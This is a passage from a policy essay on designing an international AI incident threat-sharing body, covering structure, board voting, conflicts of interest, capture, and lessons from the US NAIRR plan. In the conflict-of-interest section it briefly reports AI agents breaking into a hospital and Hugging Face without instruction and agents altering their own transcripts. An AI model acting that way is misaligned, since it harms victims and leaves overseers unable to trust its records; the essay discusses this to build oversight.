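In **a federation**, the companies send their pieces to the American and Asian offices, which forward edited versions to the central analyst. If the alert must then go through the European office to reach the French team, the hospital receives it after three hours and 40 minutes. Letting the central analyst contact the French team directly saves an hour. If the central analyst's systems fail, the regional offices can still warn people about attacks they recognise on their own.

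With **separate national bodies**, the American body has one piece, the Singaporean body has the other, and neither has reason to alert France. If every body sent each suspicious clue to all the others, the French body would find the match itself and phone the hospital after an hour and 40 minutes, as quickly as with one centre. But ten national bodies would need up to 45 agreements between pairs, and every country would receive every clue. Countries that choose separate bodies usually do so because they don't want to share that much.

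Working hours could matter more than the structure. If the federation's American office closed for the weekend, the provider's piece would wait until 9 a.m. on Monday in Washington, 37 hours after the attack began. Keeping two people on duty around the clock in each of five offices would take about 50 staff, 20 more than the $20 million budget provides for the whole warning desk. It would be cheaper to divide the desk's 30 staff among three offices about eight hours apart. Each office's ten people could keep six on duty for eight hours a day, and the office on duty would handle edited clues from everywhere.

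The history of national response teams supports a federation. When another worm spread in 1989, the existing teams coordinated badly, so they founded FIRST the following year. It now connects hundreds of teams in more than 100 countries. FIRST helps teams find trusted contacts and maintains common rules, such as the colour labels that show how widely a recipient may share a message. But it has no central desk that compares members' raw evidence, which is the main job of the proposed body. FIRST is therefore evidence that independent teams will accept common rules, but not that they can piece together an attack when the evidence is scattered among them.

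CERT-EU, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues use as an example of separate bodies, is closer to a single centre for one large organisation because it protects the EU's own institutions. The EU's network of national response teams is a better example.

On balance, the founder should choose the federation, with the direct line to national teams. Raw records can stay in the region where members sent them, which makes European data law easier to follow. The extra hour is a real drawback, and the founder should try to shorten it by agreeing in advance which clues an office may forward without a check.

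### A board of 15

The board should set the budget and rules and appoint the director, but it should never vote on individual alerts, because the analyst on duty has to be able to send a warning at any hour without asking anyone. A small board is better at regular oversight than a yearly meeting of all 250 members. *International AI Institutions* cites a similar argument by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks an AI agency could learn from the IAEA, where the board, rather than the annual conference, oversees the agency's work.

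Suppose the board has 15 seats:

- five for model and cloud providers
- three for sponsoring governments
- three for defenders, such as hospitals, ISACs and response teams
- three for independent experts
- one for an independent chair

An ordinary decision needs eight votes and a rule change needs ten, so six votes can block a rule change. No group has six seats, so no group can block one alone. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises that no vendor or industry segment will control SAFE's findings, and these seat limits and vote thresholds turn that promise into specific rules.

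The providers are still powerful, because the other ten members can change a rule against their wishes only if all ten agree. Providers and sponsors together also have eight votes, enough to pass any ordinary decision, and they supply nearly all the money. The founder should therefore require the budget and the director's appointment to each get at least two votes from the defenders, independents or chair.

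Requiring consensus would be worse. It would give every member a veto, including a company whose agent had just broken into a hospital.

Members could fill the five provider seats by company size, with the large companies choosing two board members, the medium-sized ones one and the small ones two. This is fairer than tying votes to fees, which would give the ten large companies in the mixed budget 64% of the votes, because they pay $7 million of the members' $11 million. It is also fairer than one vote per member, which would give the 200 small companies 80%.

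This also limits the effect of ties between companies. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in Anthropic. If those five companies held all five seats, each would have ties to at least one other.

The independent directors need protection from those who fund the body. A panel outside the body should nominate them and the chair, and the board should need ten votes to reject a nominee. Each should serve a single four-year term, so that nobody has to please the members to be reappointed.

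### When a member's own model causes the incident

The hardest conflict of interest arises when the company with the best evidence also has the most to lose from sharing it. Suppose the analysts find that the agent in the Lyon hospital belongs to a large member and that nobody told it to go there. The company knows what task the agent had and can stop it, but it also pays the body $700,000 a year and may have a seat on the board.

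Companies' own reports are useful but not enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, acknowledges that OpenAI's agents were running with reduced safeguards in the Hugging Face case, and presents the case as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards. The industry may well need them, but a victim would also want to know what OpenAI in particular did wrong. GovAI found that the voluntary investigations of recent incidents, including this one, produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

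The body's rules should settle three things before such a case arises.

The analysts warn the hospital immediately and tell it whose agent is responsible, so it knows whom to ask for help. At the same time, they ask the company to stop the agent and preserve its records. They contact a named person by phone, since OpenAI's agents were able to alter their own transcripts and a rogue agent might also read internal messages. Other members receive the technical clues without the company's name.

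Telling a hospital who broke into it makes a lawsuit more likely, and some companies may refuse to join the body because of this. But a public-security mandate would mean very little if the body withheld that information.

Any analyst on loan from the company involved in a case steps aside from it. Board members from all five provider seats, including the company's competitors, can answer technical questions, but they then leave the room and take no part in decisions about publishing the case. Competitors are excluded because they might want to embarrass the company, or to protect it in the hope of similar treatment later. A sponsoring government also steps aside if its own agency was running the agent or is investigating the company.

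The voting rule has to change when members step aside. If the providers step aside, ten members remain, and the three sponsors could block any decision that still needed eight votes. A better rule would require a majority of the members who may vote, which is six out of ten, or four out of seven if the sponsors also step aside.

The hospital and the company can each publish their own account whenever they like. The body can't stop a victim from publishing, and Hugging Face was right to disclose its breach before it knew whose agents were involved. The body itself follows the timetable below, which takes some of its deadlines from SAFE's draft.

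| Time after analysts identify the company | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | The hospital gets a warning and the company's name | Analyst on duty |
| Within 24 hours | Other members get a usable description of the attack, without the name | Analyst on duty |
| Within 72 hours | The company tells customers whose data it may have exposed | The company, under its membership contract |
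| Within four business days | The company sends the body its own account | The company, under its membership contract |
| Within 30 days | The body publishes a preliminary report that names the company and includes its reply | Board members without a conflict |
| Within 90 days | An outside investigator publishes findings and checks the fixes | The investigator |

Cybersecurity Dive reports that SAFE's 30-day deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". Some exception is necessary because a report could reveal a flaw that other companies haven't fixed. But the company responsible for the incident shouldn't decide when the exception applies. Only board members without a conflict of interest should be able to approve a delay. Each delay should last for a fixed period, and the body should publish the reason afterwards. Police requests for a delay should go through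 the same process.

When a company reports a near miss, the body should publish the lesson without naming the company. Near misses are easy to hide and have harmed nobody outside the company, so encouraging companies to report them matters more than identifying those that do. If an agent has harmed an outsider, the public has a stronger claim to know who was responsible.

### How capture would show

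Large members or a sponsor could gain too much influence without breaking any rule. For example, analysts might follow up leads more slowly when they concern the companies that pay the most. The body should therefore publish how long it takes to warn victims, with separate figures for incidents involving large members, small members and sponsors' own agencies.

Suppose the typical delay before an alert is five hours when a small member's agent is responsible and 20 hours when a large member's is. This could be a sign of capture, but large companies' cases may be more complicated, and four such cases in a year would prove very little. An outside auditor with access to the files should compare similar cases and report publicly. The auditor should also read a sample of cases that analysts closed without an alert, because the worst favour, suppressing an alert entirely, would not show up as a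 delay.

Other signs of capture are easier to see. Large members may try to narrow the definition of an incident after having one themselves, and independents may take well-paid jobs at the companies they oversaw. A captured body might also publish many reports about Chinese or criminal attackers but hardly any about its biggest members' agents. The clearest signs of capture by a government sponsor would be private briefings for its ministry, budget threats that coincide with a particular case, and silence about its military's agents.

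*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the companies' planned standards body, which is reportedly modelled on FINRA, the body that regulates US brokers. FINRA's member firms fund it, but a government regulator oversees it and must approve most of its rule changes. Its board must also have more public members than industry members. According to The Information, the AI companies' version would have no government oversight, so it would lack one of FINRA's main protections against capture.

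The following rules would make capture of the threat-sharing body harder:

1. The body publishes board votes, members' reasons for stepping aside and all meetings between its director and large funders.
2. Staff on loan from members make up no more than a tenth of the analysts and never work on their employer's cases.
3. Independents, the chair and the director can't work for a member or sponsor for two years after they leave.
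4. Any analyst can report interference directly to the outside auditor, who doesn't answer to the board.
5. The board can't narrow the definition of an incident while a case that the change would affect is still open.
6. The defenders and independents can order an outside investigation with four of their six votes, and a reserved fund pays for it.

The last rule matters most because it prevents providers and sponsors from blocking an investigation by voting together or refusing to pay. The rule only works if the investigator can see the company's records. Every member therefore has to agree to that access in its contract when it joins, since a company is much more likely to sign before it knows whose agent will cause the next incident.

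## The US national AI research resource plan and what came of it

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggested that governments settle the questions their proposal left open by commissioning implementation plans for the ACE, modelled on the one for the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). NAIRR is a programme that gives American researchers and students access to computing power, data and AI models. Its plan came out in January 2023, so there are now nearly four years of results to judge it by.

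The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) exists because most universities can't afford the computers that advanced AI research needs. The NAIRR Task Force's plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), cites an estimate that training a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) costs $1.6 million. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

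### What Congress ordered

Congress ordered the plan in a law that took effect on 1 January 2021. It wanted to know whether a national resource was feasible and advisable, and how the government should set it up and keep it going. According to the U.S. Code, the plan had to cover nine subjects:

1. goals and measures of success
2. an owner and a governance structure
3. a way to set strategy and allocate resources
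4. the technical capabilities needed
5. barriers to using government data, with solutions
6. security and access controls
7. privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
8. long-term support, including federal money and partnerships with companies
9. each agency's role, with milestones

The law defined ownership of the resource as responsibility and accountability for building and running it, so the planners had to name an agency that Congress could later hold accountable.

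Congress gave the job to a task force of 12 technical experts, with four each from federal agencies, universities and private organisations. Members from outside government received travel expenses but no pay. The law required the task force to consult 14 groups, including the Department of Defense, private industry, and civil and disability rights organisations.

### How the task force worked

*The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (White House, 2021) announced the task force's members on 10 June 2021, about 40 days after the legal deadline for appointing them. The task force delivered its interim report on time in May 2022. Its final report was due six months later but took eight months. The task force finished the plan two years after the law was passed and had to disband within 90 days of submitting it.

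The task force held 11 public meetings, seven before the interim report and four after. It consulted 65 experts and twice asked the public for written comments. But the second request drew only 23 responses, and only eight people spoke at a public listening session in June 2022.

The members knew the subject well, partly because their employers had a stake in it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, co-chaired the task force, a majority of which recommended housing NAIRR at NSF. Another member was a vice president at Google Cloud, which could sell computing to the programme. Dan Stanzione, who ran the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and Michael Norman, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, were also members. Frank Würthwein, then interim head of San Diego's supercomputer centre, briefed the task force on ownership and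 governance.

In September 2026 NSF chose the San Diego and Texas centres to run NAIRR's operations, with Würthwein as director. They won a competition, and both have long experience running shared computers for researchers, so their selection is not evidence of favouritism. But the law that created the task force didn't bar members' institutions from bidding later. Anyone commissioning a similar plan should decide in advance whether the people who write it may compete to carry it out.

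### What the plan proposed

The task force considered giving the whole programme to one agency, which would have made responsibility clear. It decided against this because the agency would probably have favoured researchers in its own field. It proposed instead to divide the work:

- **NSF** would be the administrative home. An office of eight to ten federal staff would pay and oversee the operator.
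- **A steering committee** of senior officials from several agencies would set the strategy, approve the budget and choose the operator. The agencies would also pay for the computers and data.
- **An independent operating entity**, outside government, would run the service from day to day. It would build the website through which researchers apply, and train and support them. It wouldn't run most of the computers itself, because universities, national laboratories and companies would provide those.
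- **Four advisory boards** would cover science, technology, ethics and users' needs. Each would have six to eight members serving three-year terms.
- **An outside evaluator** would report every year.

Under the plan, staff would decide within two weeks on small requests, worth about $1,000 of computing, and panels of experts would meet every quarter to judge larger ones. Agencies could also attach computing credits to their own research grants, and the operator's director would keep 5 to 10% of resources in reserve for emergencies such as a pandemic.

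For security, the task force wanted two zones. The open zone would be easy to use and suitable for classrooms. The secure zone would hold sensitive material, such as health records and confidential government data, and admit only vetted researchers with approved projects. The task force expected the open zone to start first because the legal questions about sensitive data would take longer to settle.

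The timetable had four phases. In the first year Congress would provide the money and NSF would choose the operator. In the second phase the operator would hire staff, write its policies and connect the first computers. In the third it would open a basic service within nine months of its appointment, or 21 months from the programme's launch. The fourth phase, full operation, would begin by the fourth year.

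A short box in the plan offered a quicker alternative. NSF could run a pilot on existing computers while it built the permanent service, then close the pilot when that service was ready.

### The $2.6 billion budget

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and data providers | $375 million | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating entity | $70 million | $60 million | $370 million |
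| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| **Total** | **$450 million** | **$440 million** | **$2.65 billion** |

The task force rounded the total to $2.6 billion. In its summary, it allotted the operating entity $55 million to $65 million a year, slightly less than the first-year figure in its budget table.

The providers' money would come in three rounds of $750 million each, one every two years. Each round would fund at least six providers for up to six years, and no provider could receive more than $200 million. Once all three rounds were running, the government could replace about a third of the equipment every two years, so researchers would always have some recent machines without losing all the familiar ones at once.

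To estimate the cost, the task force started with what one agency had spent on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021. Researchers had asked for more computing time than the machines could supply. Meeting the demand would have cost just over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or roughly $53 million per 1,000 users.

At that rate, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people. But the task force expected enough capacity at full operation to give 150,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each. Computing gets cheaper over time and students use less of it than specialists, which may explain the difference. The budget was a rough estimate of what a good service might cost, and Congress had not told the task force how much it was willing to spend.

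The task force also drafted a law for Congress to pass. It would have authorised $440 million a year from 2023 to 2028.

### What the government built

Congress has not passed that law. Members introduced a version called the CREATE AI Act in 2023 and tried again in the House in March 2025, according to MeriTalk's *House Members Take Another Swing at CREATE AI Act*. Senators introduced a new version on 29 April 2026, according to AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* also reported on the Senate bill.

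The House bill cleared committee (House Science Committee Republicans, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act*, 2026). But in September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills the committee had approved that summer had reached the House floor. Jay Obernolte, who also sponsors the NAIRR bill, hoped to combine the parts of his AI package for a December vote. There is no sign that a NAIRR law has passed since.

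In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot in line with the task force's recommendations. The pilot opened in January 2024, a year after the plan, with computing and other help from federal agencies and from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2025 it had the support of 14 agencies and 28 private partners and had helped more than 400 research teams, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*.

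President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025) reported that the House bill's sponsors wanted to protect NAIRR's funding from the change. An NSF spokesman told FedScoop in 2025 that the pilot was still running. It was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but NSF is now making NAIRR a lasting part of its research infrastructure.

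In September 2025, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, with full proposals due the following February. Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) announced on 1 September 2026 that San Diego's centre had won $35 million over five years and would work with the one in Texas. The money pays for running and coordinating the service, but not for buying computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

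| | Plan of January 2023 | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative home | NSF | NSF |
| Permanent law | Immediately | None |
| First service | Within 21 months | Pilot after 12 months |
| Choice of operator | Within 12 months | After more than three and a half years |
| Operator's budget | About $60 million a year | $7 million a year |
| Federal money for the whole programme | About $440 million a year | $30 million for the pilot in the 2026 spending package |
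| Users | 50,000 researchers and students at first | About 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years |

The last two rows exaggerate the gap somewhat. The $30 million figure comes from *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), which described the package shortly before its final approval. It leaves out computer time that other agencies and companies provide. NSF also pays for related work separately, and one of the data projects it funded in July 2026 will connect to NAIRR (CHTC, 2026). A research team can include many people, and NSF says the pilot has supported "thousands of innovators and students". Even so, NAIRR is much smaller than the service in the plan.

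Its goals have changed too. One of the task force's four main goals for NAIRR was to increase the diversity of people working in AI. Bruch's 2026 list of goals still includes speeding up research, training people and making AI trustworthy, but doesn't mention diversity. Bruch also reports that the new centre fits the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for using AI in science. NAIRR may have survived a change of president partly because its supporters could present the same computers as serving the new government's priorities.

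### How much the plan caused

The pilot is the strongest evidence that the plan mattered. The task force suggested running one on existing machines, and the president told NSF to follow the task force's recommendations. Without the plan, the White House might still have ordered help for university researchers in 2023, because ChatGPT had made AI a political priority. But NSF would have found it much harder to launch a programme with other agencies and companies in 90 days if nobody had already worked out what the programme should do.

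The plan also influenced the bills. The task force's draft law has sections called "Resources of the NAIRR" and "NAIRR processes and procedures", and the 2026 Senate bill, the *CREATE AI Act* (U.S. Congress), has sections with the same names. A House text from September (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) included a steering group of agencies much like the one in the plan. Borrowing from the plan saved the drafters work, but it hasn't yet led to a law.

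The plan's influence on how NAIRR operates is less clear. The new centre will coordinate providers, run the website, and train and support users, which closely matches the role the plan gave its operating entity. But NSF was already paying universities to run shared computers, and the task force borrowed heavily from those programmes. NSF might well have chosen a similar arrangement without the plan.

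Some of the research would have happened anyway. Before the pilot, scientists could apply for time on NSF's shared machines, and health researchers could get commercial cloud services through the National Institutes of Health. Some of the 900 teams would presumably have used these instead, so the number of projects doesn't measure how much research NAIRR added. The task force anticipated this problem and asked the evaluator to compare results with what would have happened without NAIRR.

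The AI Action Plan that called for the AI-ISAC also called for a NAIRR operations capability. NSF asked for bids within six weeks and had an operator about a year later, whereas the AI-ISAC has apparently yet to open. NSF had a published plan and a working pilot, which the Department of Homeland Security lacked. But NSF makes awards like this routinely, while the AI-ISAC has to persuade companies to share sensitive information, so NSF's published plan probably explains only part of the difference.

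The plan clearly failed to secure its proposed funding of $440 million a year. That sum would equal about 5% of NSF's $8.75 billion budget for 2026, though several agencies would have shared the cost. Congress was willing to order a study and let a small programme continue, but not to pay for a large one.

### Britain bought the computers first

The UK built a new supercomputer for its own AI Research Resource. In March 2023 an independent review of the country's computing needs recommended creating the resource quickly, and in that month's budget the government promised about £900 million for it and a separate, very powerful supercomputer. The government then commissioned Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025. At that time the United States was still running a pilot, mostly on machines that others already owned.

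Britain's AI Research Resource also had funding problems. In August 2024 a new government shelved £500 million that its predecessor had promised for expanding the resource, saying that nobody had budgeted for it. Five months later the same government accepted a recommendation to make the resource at least 20 times larger by 2030. Work on Isambard-AI continued because the government had already committed the money and construction was under way.

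The two countries aren't perfectly comparable. A British government with a parliamentary majority can usually pass its own budget, whereas an American president needs Congress to agree. Britain was also mainly buying machines, which is simpler than getting a dozen or more agencies to contribute to a shared service. But in both countries, a service or machine that researchers were using or would soon be able to use survived a change of government. The larger promises were much easier to drop.

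### What a commissioned plan can and cannot do

A commissioned plan can settle arguments before there is any money to fight over. The NAIRR task force got officials, academics and companies to agree on most of a design, and it named an owner even though its members weren't unanimous. When a president wanted quick results nine months later, NSF had a plan to start from. This readiness matters because political attention often comes suddenly and doesn't last.

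A plan can't guarantee funding or bind a later government to its goals. Congress asked for this one by law, received it from respected experts and has had a draft bill since January 2023, yet the operator has about an eighth of the annual budget the task force thought it needed. NAIRR also still lacks a law of its own, so Congress could end it by refusing to fund it.

The task force could have prepared better for getting much less than it asked for. It worked out the full service in detail but described the pilot only in a short box, because it assumed the permanent service would replace the pilot in the second year. Instead, the pilot was almost all that researchers got for two and a half years. A plan that also set out what to build with $30 million a year, and what to leave out, would have been more useful to the people who had to run NAIRR on roughly that amount.

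## Writing an implementation plan for the body

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want Congress to commission the NAIRR-style plan for the ACE, and they want the planners to work closely with industry. They would prioritize the institution's design, its funding and governance, the breadth of its membership and the legal uncertainties. They also think middle powers should consider commissioning their own plans.

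A founder can already make reasonable guesses about most of these, but nobody knows how much it would cost a small cloud host to prepare its records, or whether analysts could match those records with a model provider's. A useful plan would replace the most important guesses with evidence.

### Who could commission it

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Congress has ordered such a plan. House members introduced several AI security bills that autumn. The closest is the AI Cyber Defense Act of 22 October, which would have NIST set up a roundtable of AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The roundtable would write voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defence, not exchange intelligence. But it would bring together many of the right companies, including those that supply computing,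 and Congress could add a short amendment asking it for an ACE plan as well. The roundtable couldn't settle the question of Chinese members, because the bill excludes companies with headquarters or parent companies in China.

The other bills are further away:

- A second AI Cyber Defense Act, by a different sponsor, would spend $100 million on giving infrastructure operators free access to the most advanced AI models, as Starks (2026) reported in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*.
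- A September bill would create security standards for companies to follow with AI agents, according to Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*.
- An October bill would give CISA a year to set up an internal task force on AI security, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*.
- One of the House Republicans' November bills would let CISA bring in AI specialists from universities, national laboratories and companies, as Executive Gov reported. Some of them could help to write a plan.

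Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, which could increase pressure for tough oversight of AI developers, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. A planning bill would also have an obvious group of sponsors. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, had formed a group that wants to bring developers, independent experts and officials together after AI incidents. One of its leaders, George Whitesides, co-sponsored the October bill on the NIST roundtable.

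The White House could commission a plan faster than Congress could. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force (ExecutiveGov, *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*), and foreign companies would be suspicious of a plan commissioned by the head of US intelligence.

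A few middle powers should therefore commission the plan together, which would be a sensible way to explore the cooperation mechanism mentioned in the Paris declaration. Singapore, the Netherlands and Finland could start, using Singapore's proposed reporting pilot as one source of evidence. Congress could order a shorter study of US law, since no foreign government can tell American companies what they may share.

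### What to copy from NAIRR's plan

The NAIRR plan has four features worth copying: a legal mandate with set questions and a deadline, a task force with mixed membership, a named owner and a phased budget. Several governments can't easily pass one law, but they can sign a joint document commissioning the plan, which contains the same questions and names the official who must reply to the plan.

Other parts transfer badly, because the two institutions do very different things.

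| | NAIRR | Threat-sharing body |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One country | Many countries |
| Largest cost | Computing and data, about 85% of the planned budget | Staff, about 70% of a $20 million budget |
| Secrets | Could start with an open service and add a secure one later | Holds sensitive records from the first day |
| What companies do | Sell or donate computing | Give evidence to a body that also serves their rivals |
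| Who can order it into existence | Congress | No single government |

The most important difference from NAIRR is that this body needs rival companies to agree to join. If a cloud company had refused to join NAIRR, the government could have bought computing from another one, but nobody else can supply OpenAI's records. So the planners need to negotiate with the companies while they write, and the finished plan should include signed commitments, which would be much more useful than a chapter on why companies ought to join.

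The body's planners should publish their plan and take public comments, as NAIRR's planners did. They should keep detection methods in a confidential annex, because attackers would also read the published plan.

### Who should write it

A group of 12 is large enough, with three members each from the commissioning governments, model and cloud providers, defenders such as hospitals and response teams, and independent experts in law, privacy and security. Eight full-time staff would do most of the research and drafting. NAIRR's outside members worked unpaid, which large employers can afford, but members from hospitals and small hosts should be paid because they couldn't otherwise spare the time.

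Companies that employ panel members should not be able to bid for the body's first contract to supply computing or host its systems. They can and should still join the body. The panel should also publish any disagreements. If the cloud providers reject a rule that everyone else supports, a founder needs to know before building anything that depends on that rule.

### Nine questions

The commission for the new plan could set nine questions and tie each to a decision, so that the planners don't spend a month on a question whose answer wouldn't affect any decision.

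| Question | Evidence needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Could an existing body do the job? | Written answers from SAFE and the Frontier Model Forum on adding a fast channel and analysts | Extend one of them or found a new body |
| What is the least data that reveals an attack? | Past cases, replayed with one type of information removed at a time | Which records members send |
| Which companies does it need first? | The services attackers used in known cases, including small hosts | Minimum membership for opening |
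| What may members share? | Legal opinions from the US, the EU and Singapore | Approved records and where to keep them |
| What does sharing cost a member? | Staff hours recorded in the pilot | Fees, free places and subsidies |
| Who will pay, and for how long? | Signed commitments | Size of the first budget |
| Who can overrule whom? | A rehearsal in which a large member's own agent causes the incident | Legal form, board and voting rules |
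| How quickly can it warn outsiders? | Practice alerts to hospitals in several countries, including at weekends | Number of offices and working hours |
| Does it find attacks that companies miss? | Results of the pilot | Open, change or stop |

On competition law, the planners can ask the US Justice Department to review the proposed arrangement and state whether it intends to challenge it. In 2014 the department reviewed a proposed platform on which companies would share cyber threat information, and said it did not intend to challenge the plan. A similar statement about AI companies would reassure members' lawyers more than a chapter of legal analysis. The statement should also cover the boycott problem described earlier, which arises when several companies receive the same warning about a customer.

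The planners should also budget for three sizes of the body, because NAIRR's planners worked out only the expensive version in detail. With $20 million a year, the body could employ the 70 staff described earlier. With $10 million, it could keep the full warning desk of 30 people, employ ten others on research, software and law, and spend $2 million on computing and security. With $5 million, it could employ 20 people and keep three seats staffed day and night. The smallest version couldn't research new ways to trace agents, but it could still take reports, compare them and warn victims.

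### Six months of planning instead of 19

At NAIRR's pace, the body would take about 19 months to plan and 21 more to offer a first service, 40 months in total. The table compares this with a six-month plan and a 12-month pilot that start together, assuming the planners begin in March 2027.

| | NAIRR's pace | Plan and pilot together |
|---|---|---|
| Members start sharing | July 2030 | June 2027, in the pilot |
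| Planners finish | October 2028 | September 2027 |
| Pilot ends | No pilot | March 2028 |
| Permanent service opens | July 2030 | September 2028 |

The first three months of the pilot would be spent on contracts, legal checks and software, leaving nine months for live sharing. The September plan would use results from the first three months of sharing and state which recommendations depend on later results. In March 2028 the governments would receive the full results and decide whether to go ahead. If they did, they would have six months to hire staff and move the pilot's systems into the permanent body.

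Six months is short but realistic. In October 2026 CISA gave itself 180 days to publish an implementation plan for its new four-year strategy, according to GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software*. CISA's task is easier because it is planning its own work and doesn't need rivals to agree. But the body's planners would have a much narrower subject and a detailed proposal to start from.

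Getting funding could delay the planners more than writing the plan. An American philanthropy told the Paris Peace Forum that it needs about five months, at best, to go from a call for proposals to a payment. The funders therefore need to commit before the planners start.

The work would cost about $6 million in total, which is a small sum. At $200,000 a year each, eight staff would cost $800,000 for six months. Legal opinions, travel and payments to panel members might add $700,000. The pilot would need about 15 people for a year, enough to staff two seats day and night and have five people working on research, software and law. They would cost $3 million, and computing, security and outside testing perhaps another $1.5 million. Three governments could pay $1.5 million each, and donors could cover the remaining $1.5 million. One possible donor is the Hewlett Foundation, which helped fund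 the ACE report. According to the Forum, in July 2026 the foundation pledged $100 million over five years to a technology and security programme whose first priority is protecting critical infrastructure against AI-enabled threats.

### Whether planning wastes time

One objection to writing a plan is that agents are already breaking into companies. Researchers told the Paris Peace Forum that some threat scenarios go out of date while they are still preparing their projects. The Forum reports that, as of early 2026, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, the length would grow about 14-fold in 18 months and more than 350-fold in 40. The trend may not last that long, but a plan written at NAIRR's pace would probably describe agents unlike those in use by the time it was finished.

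Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws, shows how fast a government can move, even though it launched 12 days late. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 with a 30-day deadline, and the White House launched it on 14 July, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. It helped that the government could take reports through an existing web platform at Carnegie Mellon University, as Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains.

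But the government launched Gold Eagle without specifying who would run the clearinghouse day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). The White House also declined to name the companies taking part (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026). A month later, experts thought the government's promises were overblown, though they expected the clearinghouse to help somewhat in deciding what to patch first (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

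Companies can tolerate some of this uncertainty when they report software flaws, but they are much less likely to share records of their customers' agents without knowing who will read them.

A rough calculation shows how much delay is reasonable. Suppose a badly designed body protects nobody and lasts three years before someone replaces it. Six months of planning delays protection by six months, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of building the wrong body by more than 6/36, or 17 percentage points. Planning for 19 months, as NAIRR did, would have to cut it by 53 points. A 17-point reduction seems achievable when nobody has yet tested whether the basic idea works, but a 53-point reduction is hard to believe.

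The calculation assumes that attacks do the same amount of harm each month. If the harm grows, the early months matter less than the later ones, but a bad body also does more damage. Three years may also be too short, since CISA kept paying for its automated sharing service even as most participants left. The pilot provides some protection during the planning, so waiting loses less than six months' worth of protection.

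### Why counting signals misleads

The pilot needs measures of success, and the number of signals that members share is one of the worst, though it is the easiest. Suppose a hostile agent changes its internet address every hour. A member that reports each address sends 24 signals a day, most of them useless by the time anyone reads them. Another member sends one description of how the agent moves through a network, which would help members catch it all year. Measured by signals shared, the first member would contribute thousands of times as much over that year.

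Comparisons of existing threat feeds (lists of suspicious addresses, websites or files that organisations buy or download) give several more reasons for caution. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Vector Guo Li and colleagues, 2019) examined 47 feeds of internet addresses. It found that most of the addresses appeared in only one feed, and it found little evidence that bigger feeds contained better data.

Paying for the data doesn't solve the problem. Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading commercial suppliers in *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020). Even for 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track, the suppliers' indicators overlapped by only 2.5% to 4% on average. When both listed the same indicator, one listed it about a month after the other on average.

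Low overlap between suppliers could mean that each sees a different part of the same attacks, which would be a good argument for pooling. It could also mean that both collect many worthless signals. Counting signals can't show which explanation is right, and neither can measuring the share that are new to recipients, since nearly 100% of a list of random addresses would be new to them.

Many signals also arrive too late. Harm Griffioen and colleagues followed 24 free feeds in 2020 and found that most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them.

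The best evidence for a narrow body comes from the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group from the pandemic with more than 4,000 members. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) examined the coalition's list of malicious websites. Existing detection systems had already flagged about 58% of the sites when the coalition listed them, but only 25% of those connected to COVID-19. These COVID-19 sites made up no more than 4% of the list, because the coalition mostly repackaged what the industry already had. The coalition added a lot of new information about COVID-19 threats but very little about others, despite the impressive size of its list.

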